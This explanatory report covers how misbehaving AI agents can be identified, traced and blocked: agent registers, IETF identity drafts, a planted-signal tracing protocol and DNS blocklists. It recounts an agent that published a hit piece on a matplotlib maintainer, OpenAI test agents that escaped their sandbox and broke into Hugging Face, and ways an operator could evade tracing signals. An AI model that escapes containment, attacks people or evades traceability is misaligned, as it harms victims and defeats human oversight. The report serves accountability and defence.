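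The ID belongs to an instance, such as a single chat session, because a user's instructions or an attacker can make one instance misbehave without affecting others. A forum that knew only the model's name could not tell the faulty agent from thousands of harmless ones. Existing credentials, such as the token a service issues to a customer's software, identify the customer only to that service, so a forum and a code host cannot tell that they have both blocked the same agent.

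One of the paper's scenarios closely resembles the scheduling firm's weekend. A user runs an agent that makes recommendations and shows its ID to the many services it deals with. Unknown to the user, the agent malfunctions and begins to spam forums and overload websites. Each service blocks it and uses the ID to notify the vendor. After receiving several reports about the same ID, the vendor investigates and may shut the agent down and tell the user. Blocking alone would not have stopped the agent from moving on to new services. Chan and colleagues concede that a vendor might not respond.

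### Two drafts for the internet

Engineers have since written more detailed designs as Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) of Cloudflare and Amazon, describes a file called a Signature Agent Card, which the operator of a web bot publishes about itself. The card can give a name, contact addresses, the bot's purpose, the request rate to expect and the keys for checking its signatures. Nearly every field is optional. Anyone can keep a registry, which is a list of web addresses where these cards can be found. A registry can notify subscribers when an entry disappears, which would let them react quickly to the removal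 of a bad bot. The privacy section is unfinished and so far covers only the logs that registries keep of who consults them.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) describes a stricter design for a proposed Agent Transfer Protocol. Every request carries an Agent-ID, computed from a signed document that describes the agent, and an Owner-ID, which leads to the legal identity of the person or organisation responsible. Systems that follow the protocol must refuse an agent whose Agent-ID cannot be resolved. If only the owner is missing, they treat the agent as experimental. Each recorded action also includes a digital fingerprint of the record before it, so that later deletions or alterations can be detected. The draft does not yet define the format of the document that identifies the owner.

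| | Domain record | Agent ID of Chan and colleagues | Signature Agent Card | AGTP identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | A domain | One instance of an AI system | A bot, or a service that sends requests for others | An agent and its owner |
| Who supplies the entry | The holder, through a registrar | The vendor | Whoever runs the bot or service | The platform that issues the agent's identity |
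| Owner's legal name | Collected, usually hidden | Only where stakes are high | No field for it | Required, but a pseudonym can hide it |
| Standing in December 2026 | In force | Research proposal | Individual draft, expires 12 December | Individual draft, version 02 expired 3 December |

Neither draft is an IETF standard. Three authors from two big companies wrote the card. It reuses a file format that other software can already read, which should make it easier to adopt. AGTP has one author, and its identifiers work only on systems that choose to follow a new protocol.

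### What a register would need to work

A register can stop a misbehaving agent only if the agent's operator registers it, the entry is true, someone checks the entry, and the check leads to action.

Criminals register domains because an unregistered domain does not work. An agent works without being registered, so platforms would have to give operators a reason to register. Chan and colleagues suggest that platforms admit agents without IDs but limit the number of requests they can make. A careless firm would probably comply if its software attached an ID by default. A hostile operator would weigh the inconvenience of the limit against the risk of registering, and might instead pass the agent off as a human.

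Checks on new customers seem to reduce abuse of domains. INFERMAL, a 2024 study, linked checks at sign-up or before purchase to 70% fewer malicious registrations, as Domain Brief reports in *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber*. The researchers warned against basing rules on this result alone, and some of the difference may come from abusers choosing registrars that check less. Abusers could likewise choose agent registers that check less. Registrars generally have 15 days to check a new domain's contact details, but the scheduling agent's whole run takes less than three days, so a register with the same deadline might not check an agent until its run was over.

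An entry is more likely to be true if someone other than the operator writes it. A vendor already has a paying customer's account, so its IDs should be more reliable than cards that bot operators write about themselves. Vendors make mistakes too. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the documentation that an ID would link to.

Few people will read the entries in an agent register, so software would have to do most of the checking. Web browsers are an encouraging precedent because they block sites with invalid security certificates, even though people often ignore warnings. But browsers apply a clear test, and nobody has settled which facts about an agent should lead a platform to refuse it. For example, an agent with no recorded incidents may be well behaved or may just be new.

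The card's contact field works like an abuse mailbox, and whoever runs the bot can ignore it, just as the Dutch hosting company ignored most of its complaints. An ID that leads to a vendor has an advantage because reports about one agent carry the same identifier even when they come from different platforms, so staff do not have to work out that they are related.

These conditions tend to hold or fail together. A careless but honest operator may well meet the first two, and a responsive vendor can then do the rest. A hostile operator can avoid registering or lie, leaving platforms with nothing useful to check.

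### Registers as surveillance

A domain record identifies who holds a domain, but an agent's ID would accompany everything the agent does. A personal agent may book medical appointments, order books and look up political meetings. Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders could record where each ID appears, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. Governments could force vendors to reveal who the users are. If enough services favoured agents with IDs, people would have little choice but to accept this loss of privacy. Hood also concedes that someone with access to an agent's records could build a profile of its behaviour.

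Hood's remedy is to let an owner run several agents under separate Owner-IDs, so that outsiders cannot connect them. This would protect a patient or an activist, but an operator could also use it to hide the link between a blocked agent and its replacement.

Chan and colleagues would instead require IDs only for agents that have a large effect, such as those that move large sums or contact people. An agent that reads websites for its user could then remain anonymous, while the scheduling agent would need an ID because it writes to strangers. Another possibility is to require IDs only from businesses, in line with the EU's distinction between companies' and people's data. That would cover the scheduling firm, but a hostile operator could claim to be a private person.

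A vendor could also give an agent a different identifier on each platform and keep the list that connects them. Platforms could not combine their records to follow the user, but each could still report the agent to the vendor. This seems the best compromise for hosted agents, since the vendor already has the user's account and a log of the agent's calls. It does not protect users from a government that can compel the vendor to disclose its records, and those records would now include the platforms each agent has used.

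### The weekend with a register

In version one, a recipient who looks up the mail domain on Friday evening probably finds the registrar's name but not the holder's. If the domain ends in .de, the record should name the firm, and the recipient may be able to find a phone number and reach the owner that night. For a .com domain, a request for the hidden details could take 30 days, and spam does not count as urgent. In version two, a successful request produces a false name. That name could still help if the operator had used the same false details for other domains, but an agent can easily invent new details for each domain.

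An agent ID would help much more in version one, if the firm's software attached it to every message and every new account. The forum and the code host would recognize the agent when it returned under other names, and the vendor could suspend the agent on Friday night if someone at the vendor was reading reports. The vendor would have to act against the firm's account as well as the instance, because restarting the program might produce a new ID.

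In version two, there is no vendor to issue an ID or receive a report. Platforms that require an ID could turn the agent away, but they would also turn away harmless self-hosted agents whose operators can't easily get one. The operator might also copy the ID of an honest firm's agent. Unless platforms can verify that an ID belongs to the agent presenting it, their reports would lead that firm's vendor to suspend the honest firm.

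## Tracing an agent's act to the party responsible

Attribution means linking an observed act to the account or party responsible for it. An agent ID would make this much easier, but an agent can operate without one, and then someone has to work backwards from the harm.

Tracing a spamming server to the party responsible starts with the IP address that connected to the receiving mail server. The registration record for that address leads to an abuse desk, and the abuse desk to a customer. Resellers and false names can hide the customer, but by then the complainant has at least reached a company that can disconnect the server.

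With an agent, the IP address is often missing or unhelpful. A person who gets a direct message on a forum sees an account name, and only the forum's staff can see the address it connects from. That address may belong to a cloud service that runs programs for thousands of customers, some for only a few minutes. Even if the address leads to the right rented server, the model may be running on a vendor's systems, and the hosting provider may not know which vendor.

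*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribution gap between the platform where an agent acts and the vendor whose model it uses. The platform has the agent's messages, accounts and network traffic, none of which identifies the vendor. The vendor has a log of model calls, each with a time and a customer account, but it cannot see what the agent's program did with the answers. If a forum reports that an agent spammed its members at 9 p.m., the vendor has no quick way to pick out the right session from all those active then.

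The paper does not claim that agents are more anonymous than people. Investigators can still combine platform records, server logs, payments and court orders to identify the party responsible. But each case needs a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can trace them.

### An operator who chose to come forward

In February 2026 an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The project wants a human involved in every new contribution, and Shambaugh had written up this task for beginners to practise on. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison 2026).

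An AI agent published a post attacking Shambaugh, and days later nobody had claimed responsibility. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained that there was "zero traceability" to whoever was behind the agent.

A reader then showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's public activity from GitHub, the code host, and he published the result on his own site, The Shamblog. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. A person would have slept, so this was good evidence that a machine was at work, but it did not show who had started it. Shambaugh asked people running OpenClaw, the software behind the agent, to check whether this one was theirs. To prove it, the operator was to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

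Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, holds a copy of Shambaugh's account of what the operator wrote. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several vendors, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. The operator called it all a "social experiment" and denied ordering the post or reading it before it went out. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports this denial.

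Nobody can check most of this. The operator was able to publish on the agent's blog, which shows that they controlled the blog but not who they are. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person had only pretended to be an agent. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive.

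GitHub could have suspended the account at any time, but the operator could then have opened another. The model vendors could have cut off the operator's access, but nobody outside knew which vendors to ask. The operator was the only person known to be able to stop the whole agent, but left it running for six days and has never explained why.

### One break-in, two investigations

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's own security team stopped the intrusion and recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. But when the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know who was responsible. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the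 attack, but not which model the agents used or whether that model ran at a vendor or on the attacker's own machines. It reported the intrusion to the police.

OpenAI was responsible for the attack, but it first contacted Hugging Face about it as a customer. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in late August, the company got in touch on 17 July to find out whether the incident had affected its own data.

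On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. Staff traced the activity to a security test but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. The next day they went through files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service and found credentials for Hugging Face. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two while cleaning up after its own incident. Hugging Face said it had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

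SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face and OpenAI as having investigated the same intrusion from opposite ends. Hugging Face's account records could not have shown who was responsible, because the agents had used other people's credentials. The server name pointed towards OpenAI, but on its own it might have meant that the attacker had broken into OpenAI as well. The credentials were better evidence because the same distinctive strings had appeared in both investigations. A standing arrangement to exchange incident reports might have helped the companies connect their investigations sooner.

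Shutting everything down took longer, with nine days between the discovery and the last shutdown, even though OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of research models involved was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model. Staff found one more version from the same family still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

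OpenAI also had to trace its agents' actions to the people they had affected. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack and that it was notifying the services' owners.

### Disputes about the dates

In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had attacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed it. The technical report supports Fortune on this point. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, which was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

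Accounts also differ on when the companies first spoke. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI, while the technical report gives 17 July. The larger disagreement is about how slow OpenAI was. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, counts roughly ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation, but the delay was about a day if counted from OpenAI's own alert. The longer count is more relevant to a victim.

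On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, an earlier alert had led OpenAI's staff to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, lists missed signs like this as the main finding of OpenAI's report. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team had seen in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not grasp how much this mattered. So even inside one company, the people who had to respond to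 the behaviour did not have the same information as the people who had seen it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, so the dates of OpenAI's response come largely from OpenAI's own account.

Learning who was responsible also changed the nature of Hugging Face's case. Its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had had no malicious intent, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. This was not the only time a developer's agents had misbehaved. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has counted 44 cases in which big developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After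 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection because the same credentials happened to appear in both investigations. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a match deliberately, by having an authorised party plant a distinctive signal in text the agent will read. If the agent's program passes the text to a hosted model, the signal ends up in the vendor's log, next to the customer's account.

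The authorised party could be the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider acting for the victims. The authorised party first works out what the agent reads. If the agent answers messages, it can send the signal in a message. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next, for example the next machine in a series the agent has been working through, and leave the signal there. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the search finds nothing, but the mistake does not incriminate anyone else.

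The authorised party then notes when the agent read the signal and adds a small margin on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks. It sends the signal and this time window to every participating vendor, since it does not know which one the agent uses. Each vendor searches only the sessions active in that window and runs the search on its own systems, so the authorised party never sees other customers' data. The search produces a ranked list of matching sessions and the accounts behind them. The vendor can warn, slow down or suspend a customer itself, or hand over the details for an investigation.

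Operators don't have to register anything in advance or cooperate. The search would still work if an operator switched between vendors, as the one in the matplotlib case did, because one of those vendors would have received the signal. However, switching would limit what that vendor could learn about the agent's other activity.

The simplest signal is lexical, meaning a particular string of characters. The paper's example is a reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19 in a customer support message. A random code is very unlikely to appear in another customer's session, so one is enough. But the code has to reach the model intact. Software that turns speech into text may transcribe it incorrectly, and a program that shortens long conversations may leave it out. An operator who wants to avoid detection can have all incoming text reworded.

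If the operator is careless, the vendor may be able to use an even simpler method and search the model's logged answers for a sentence from the offending message, because the agent's program will often send the model's text unchanged. Such a search would not help when the harm is a flood of requests with no distinctive text, or when the program rewrites the model's answers before sending them.

A semantic signal is a property of the content, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a message or the layout of a web page. Rewording usually does not remove it, and the vendor detects it with a classifier, a program trained to recognise such properties. But many ordinary sessions have the same property. An angry message, for example, does not identify anyone, because many callers are angry.

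### Matching three signals out of five

The protocol avoids this problem by checking for a combination of properties. The authorised party draws up a list of properties, secretly picks *k* of them at random and works them all into the content. The vendor reports a session if it finds at least *m* of those *k*.

Suppose the list has 30 properties and the authorised party picks five. There are 142,506 possible choices, so an operator who knows the list is very unlikely to guess the right one. Suppose also that the classifier recognises a planted property 90% of the time, that each property seems to be present in 10% of ordinary sessions, and that the properties occur independently of each other. If 10,000 sessions were active in the window, the vendor could expect these results:

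| Properties required | Chance of finding the right session | Innocent sessions that match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | about 86 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | about 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | about 0.1 |

A low threshold tolerates a missed property or two, but it brings in more innocent customers.

### Tests on messages, web pages and security challenges

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol in three settings. For messages, they generated 200,000 artificial conversations and had a language model rewrite some of the user's turns to include the chosen properties without changing the topic or meaning. For web agents, they marked 10,000 real web pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For the third setting, they built an agent that tried to solve 15 security challenges, each with a hidden code to find, and planted signals in the pages it had to read.

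Lexical signals worked almost perfectly against operators who did not try to evade them. The search recovered every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the security challenges. On web pages, the result depended on where the code was placed. When another language model condensed the page first, the best-placed visible codes still got through more than 60% of the time.

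For semantic signals, the researchers measured how often the vendor would find a session marked with five planted properties. They repeated the test against an operator that reworded everything, and against one that knew the full list of properties and rewrote each one it found.

| Setting and rule | No evasion | General rewording | Targeted rewriting | Innocent sessions that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
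| Messages, 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages, 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Security challenges, 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Changing one part of a web page leaves its purpose evident elsewhere, because the page repeats it in headings, menus and text. A short message may express a property only once, so a single change could remove it. The figures for web pages and security challenges may be too favourable, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more material. The rate of innocent matches in the security challenges is based on only 150 sessions.

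The argument for semantic signals is that removing them should also damage the agent's work. With five planted properties and a detection threshold of three, an operator has to remove at least three to escape detection. An operator who doesn't know which five were planted would have to remove 28 of the 30 properties on the list to be certain of escaping. In a separate test with nine planted properties, targeted rewriting more than doubled the length of messages and lost over a quarter of their names and numbers, and the vendor still found 84.7% of the marked conversations. In the security challenges, rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% with six planted properties. The researchers did not measure this damage in the five-property tests, so it is unclear how much the agent's work would suffer if an operator got the detection rate for messages down to 19%.

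An operator could also discard any incoming content that has too many of the listed properties. But ordinary content has them too, so avoiding a rule that requires six of the nine would mean discarding 84% of unmarked conversations. That would ruin a romance scam, which depends on keeping victims talking, but a spammer who sends thousands of messages and needs only a few replies might accept it.

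### Vendors, false matches and the right to ask

The protocol cannot trace self-hosted agents because no vendor has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators often use vendors, since hosted models are convenient and the most capable. For example, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets. Hosted models may not remain more capable for long, as OpenAI expects openly available models to soon reach capabilities comparable to those of its test agents.

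Vendors also have to keep logs for long enough, search them when asked and report the result honestly, even if it points to a large customer. The search must cover the right logs. If Hugging Face had planted a code for the agents in July, a search of OpenAI's customer accounts would have missed it, because the agents were running in one of OpenAI's internal tests. Planting a signal can also conflict with stopping the harm, since the agent has to stay active long enough to read it.

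Even a low false-match rate flags many innocent sessions when a vendor has many active at once. At 1.5%, 10,000 active sessions produce 150 false matches and at most one correct match. The paper mentions vendors with millions of simultaneous sessions. With nine planted properties and a threshold of six, the rate falls to 0.2% and the vendor finds 79% of marked conversations, but a million sessions still produce 2,000 false matches.

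The authorised party could repeat the exercise with new properties and look for accounts that match both times. If chance matches were independent, a second round would reduce the 2,000 to about four, though the right account would have only about a 62% chance of matching both times. But a large customer running thousands of sessions at once would probably have at least one matching session in each round. Before it suspends anyone, the vendor should therefore check whether a matching account's logged answers fit what the victim saw.

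Lexical signals produce almost no matches by chance, but they can still lead to the wrong account. If a forum puts a code on a public page, every agent that reads the page will pass the code to a vendor, including agents working for ordinary members. A hostile operator who noticed the code could send it to a competitor's agent. Sending the code in a private reply to the offending account is safer, and checking the logged answers would also help.

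People with bad motives would want the power to make such requests. A government could plant a code on a dissident website and ask vendors to identify whose agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept requests only from authenticated parties with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests, and keep a record for audits. Authentication would have to be strict, because forged police requests have fooled large companies.

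But strict rules can also shut out victims. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems with hosted models, the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A sensible rule would have vendors warn or suspend a customer in response to a well-supported request from a platform, but reveal the customer's name only through a legal process. A mistake would then cause an innocent customer some disruption without violating their privacy.

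### The weekend traced

The scheduling firm's agent reads each refusal to decide what to do next. A platform could therefore put a random code in the refusal, where only the agent's program would receive it. Suppose the forum does this at 9 p.m. on Friday and sends the code and the time to the vendors.

In version one, the firm's program passes the refusal to the model unchanged. The vendor finds the code in a single session under the firm's real name. The log also contains the model's commands to send hundreds of similar messages. If the vendor suspends the account by 10 p.m., the agent sends about 2,600 messages instead of 40,000. The vendor can also phone the owner. If the code host also makes a request, the vendor can see that both platforms are dealing with the same customer, even though the agent uses different names on each.

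All this assumes people are on duty at both the forum and the vendor on a Friday night. A small forum would probably have no arrangement with any vendor, so it would have to persuade a larger organisation to ask on its behalf.

In version two, every vendor reports that it found nothing. The forum learns very little from this, because the result would be the same if the agent had skipped the refusal or used a vendor outside the scheme. The server's IP address still leads to the hosting provider, which has a false name for the operator and a record of a payment. Investigators might be able to trace the payment, but probably not by Monday morning. The hosting provider can switch off the server without identifying the operator, though by then the operator may have copied the model and the agent's program to another machine.

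## Shared blocklists: how they work and how accurate they are

A blocklist is a shared list of addresses, domains or other identifiers whose traffic subscribers may refuse. Networks can refuse traffic from a spamming server without waiting for its hosting provider to act. But a mail provider that relies only on its own experience has to let some spam through before it knows which servers to refuse. With a blocklist, it can refuse a server that has so far sent spam only to others.

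A blocklist's maintainer decides what to list, and each subscriber decides what to do about the entries. Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, describe an entry as the maintainer's opinion. A list blocks mail only when subscribers act on it, and a mail administrator who refuses messages on a maintainer's advice is still responsible for refusing them. More than 700 public lists existed when they wrote. Lewis and Sergeant would let maintainers use any criteria, as long as they state them accurately.

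### From a routing feed to a mail filter

In 1997 the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began keeping a list of addresses that had sent them spam or done other things they objected to. As word spread, they began to distribute it as a routing feed, which let subscribers' routers discard all traffic from the listed addresses (Levine, 2010, *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*). The list became known as the Real-time Blackhole List.

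The routing feed cut off web traffic and everything else along with the spam. Many network managers wanted to block spam but were not prepared to take a routing feed. Eric Ziegast, who worked for Vixie's company, thought it would be enough to refuse mail. Vixie (2008) recalls in *History Question* that in October 1997 Ziegast converted the routing file into DNS records and wrote a four-line rule that made the company's mail server look up each sender there. This version soon became more popular than the routing feed. Mail servers already used the DNS to find where to deliver messages, so subscribing took little more than a change of settings.

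### One lookup, step by step

Suppose the scheduling agent's server has the address 192.0.2.10 and connects to a mail provider that subscribes to a list called bad.example.com. In the format Levine describes, the provider's server reverses the order of the four numbers, adds the name of the list, and looks up 10.2.0.192.bad.example.com in the DNS. The DNS usually returns 127.0.0.2 if the agent's address is listed. Otherwise, the name does not exist and the provider accepts the connection.

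That answer is a code in the form of an IP address. Addresses that begin with 127 lead back to the machine that uses them, so a program that mistakes the code for a real address will not send traffic to another machine. The code can also give the reason for the entry. A maintainer might use 127.0.0.2 for badly configured mail relays, 127.0.0.4 for machines infected with malware, and 127.0.0.6 for machines that are both.

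DNS blocklists reverse each IP address because domain names put their most general part last, whereas IP addresses put it first. All 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2 therefore have names ending in 2.0.192.bad.example.com, so the maintainer can list the whole block with a single wildcard entry.

A second DNS record can explain the entry, often with a link to a page about it. Mail servers commonly copy this text into their refusal, so the sender learns which list to contact. Other subscribers add the result to a score that also reflects the message's content, rather than refusing the message outright. The subscriber's server stores the answer to avoid repeating the query. For a list of active spam sources, it might keep the answer for a few minutes.

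Lists of domains work much the same way, except that the name is not reversed. A filter looks up the domain from a link in the message, so it can catch an advertisement no matter which machine sent it. Some chat services also use this kind of lookup to check people who try to connect.

Levine points out that subscribers give a stranger partial control of their servers. Some maintainers who wanted to close a list have set it to report every address on the internet as listed, so subscribers who hadn't noticed would refuse everyone. Every address list should therefore include 127.0.0.2 as a test entry and leave out 127.0.0.1, so that subscribers' software can periodically check that the first is listed and the second is not.

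### How addresses get on and off a list

Many blocklist entries come from spam traps, which are email addresses that nobody uses, so nobody can have asked for the mail they receive. Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian (2008), in *Shades of Grey*, explain that spammers' software collects these addresses from web pages. The maintainer then lists any machine that sends mail to more than a certain number of traps.

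Other lists rely on reports from people and companies that have been attacked. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) studied several such services and found that subscribers often cannot tell how a given address was detected, because the service combines the reports before passing them on. These lists can cover attacks that never reach a spam trap, but they also include the reporters' mistakes.

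Some maintainers publish a third kind of list, which covers whole ranges of home addresses whether or not any abuse has come from them. Home computers normally send mail through their access provider's mail server, so mail that arrives directly from a home connection probably comes from an infected machine. Subscribers must check only the address of the machine that connects to their mail server. If they checked every address in a message's header, they would also refuse mail that people had sent from home through their provider's server.

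Lewis and Sergeant recommend that entries expire unless the reason for them persists, because addresses change hands. An automated list that detects abuse quickly can drop entries soon after adding them and relist them if the abuse resumes. An entry for a known bad actor's address block can stay until somebody asks for its removal and the maintainer confirms that it meets the criteria for removal. Practice varies widely. Of the lists Li and colleagues examined, one kept entries for 90 days and another for 30.

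Anyone who wants an address removed sooner has to ask the maintainer. Lewis and Sergeant say maintainers should provide a private way to ask and should respond promptly. Their guide also advises mail administrators to avoid lists that charge for removal, according to Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012). A maintainer who earns money from removals has an incentive to list too many addresses.

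### How much spam the lists catch

In 2004 Jung and Sit found that 80% of the addresses that had sent spam to their network were on blocklists. But they checked the blocklists two months after recording the traffic, so some addresses may have been listed too late to stop those messages.

For *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006), Ramachandran and Feamster registered a domain with no real users, so all the mail it received was spam. They collected more than ten million messages over 17 months and checked each sender against eight blocklists as its message arrived. Nearly 80% of the spam came from machines on at least one list, but the best single list covered only about half. Because the sample included no legitimate mail, the experiment could not show how often the same lists would have blocked innocent senders.

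Sinha and colleagues measured both kinds of error on a university network with more than 7,000 machines. The network received 1,074,508 emails over about ten days in June 2008, and the widely used filter SpamAssassin classed roughly 80% of them as spam. The researchers checked the senders against four blocklists. The table applies the error rates they found to 10,000 messages, 8,000 of them spam and 2,000 legitimate.

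| Blocklist | Share of spam caught | Share of legitimate mail caught | Spam refused | Legitimate messages refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 1.6% | 0.2% | 128 | 4 |
| SORBS | 35.2% | 9.5% | 2,816 | 190 |
| SpamCop | 65.1% | 2.3% | 5,208 | 46 |
| Spamhaus | 63.7% | 0.6% | 5,096 | 12 |

SORBS did badly partly because it listed six of Google's mail servers, which carried much legitimate mail. The figures also depend on SpamAssassin, which can consult blocklists itself and so is not entirely independent of them. When the researchers made the filter slightly less likely to label a message spam, the share of legitimate mail caught by Spamhaus rose from 0.6% to 4.0%. At that rate, the table would show 80 wrongly refused messages rather than 12.

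A subscriber can combine lists in different ways. Refusing mail from addresses on at least one of SORBS, SpamCop and Spamhaus would have stopped 79% of the spam but also about 11% of the legitimate mail, because the three lists mostly made different mistakes. Refusing mail only from addresses on both SpamCop and Spamhaus would still have stopped about 57% of the spam and almost no legitimate mail. This is a good argument for counting listings toward a spam score.

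### When most of the traffic is harmless

The number of legitimate messages a subscriber refuses depends on how much of the traffic is spam as well as on the list's error rates. If a share *s* of *N* messages is spam, and the list catches a share *d* of the spam and a share *f* of the legitimate mail, the subscriber refuses *N* × *s* × *d* spam messages and *N* × (1 − *s*) × *f* legitimate ones.

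If 80% of incoming mail is spam, about one in 400 refusals based on a list with Spamhaus's error rates is a mistake. If a platform for AI agents used a list with the same error rates and received 10,000 messages, of which 1% were abusive, it would refuse 64 of the 100 abusive messages and 59 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so nearly half its refusals would be mistakes. With SORBS's error rates, it would refuse 35 of the abusive messages and about 940 of the harmless ones.

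Mail administrators could tolerate imperfect blocklists because most of the mail they received was spam. A platform whose visiting agents mostly behave well would need a much more accurate list, or would have to respond to a listing with something milder than refusal, such as a message limit.

### How little the lists overlap

Blocklists now cover much more than spam, and companies sell feeds of addresses that scan networks, guess passwords or control malware. Li and colleagues compared 47 address feeds, free and paid, from December 2017 to July 2018. Among feeds of scanning machines, 73% of the entries appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for password guessing and over 97% for each of the other four categories, which included spam.

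Because feeds with little overlap could each cover a different part of the problem, the researchers measured how much the scanning feeds covered together. They monitored a block of more than 16 million largely unused addresses, where a machine that contacts many in quick succession is almost certainly scanning. In three months they saw 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the scanning feeds combined listed fewer than 2% of them, and only around 10% of those that had probed more than 10,000 of the monitored addresses in a day.

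In 33 of the 47 feeds, the researchers also found at least one address that no network was announcing around the time it was listed, so nobody could have used it to log in anywhere. In 21 feeds, they found addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. A company that automatically blocked everything on one of those 21 feeds could have cut off its own staff's access to such sites.

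Paying more does not seem to solve the problem. *A different cup of TI*, a study of commercial threat feeds, found that two vendors had few entries in common, and that those entries reached the slower vendor's feed about a month later on average. In interviews, 14 security professionals who used paid feeds seemed less troubled by poor coverage than researchers had assumed. They cared more about saving their analysts' time. That priority makes sense if analysts use a feed to investigate alerts, but poor coverage still matters to anyone who relies on a feed to keep attackers out.

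### Innocent people at a listed address

Collateral blocking is the refusal of innocent traffic that shares an identifier with abusive traffic. Some maintainers cause it on purpose by listing a whole range of addresses because a few of them have sent spam. Lewis and Sergeant see nothing wrong with this as long as maintainers disclose it, since subscribers can then choose a more cautious list. But the people whose mail is blocked have no say in which list the recipient's provider uses.

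Even a blocklist entry for a single address can affect many people, because access providers often give several customers the same address at once or move an address from one customer to another. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, looked for both kinds of reused address on 151 public blocklists over 83 days. They identified shared addresses by contacting users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and checking whether several of them answered from the same address. For reassigned addresses, they used the logs of small measuring devices that volunteers keep at home, and counted only address ranges where a device's address changed about once a day.

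About 60% of the lists contained at least one address that more than one person was using at the same time, and about 53% contained at least one from a range whose addresses were reassigned daily. The researchers detected only two users behind most of the shared addresses, but 78 behind one of them. The true numbers are probably much higher, because the researchers could count only people using BitTorrent at the time.

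Maintainers took three days on average to remove addresses in ranges that change daily. By then, the person who caused the entry has probably moved to another address, and two innocent customers may have been given the listed one. The longest entries lasted the entire 44-day monitoring period.

These figures count the people who could have lost access; how many actually did depends on how subscribers used the lists. The researchers also surveyed 65 network operators, of whom 85% used blocklists and 59% used them to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered questions about reused addresses, 76% thought that changing addresses made the lists inaccurate.

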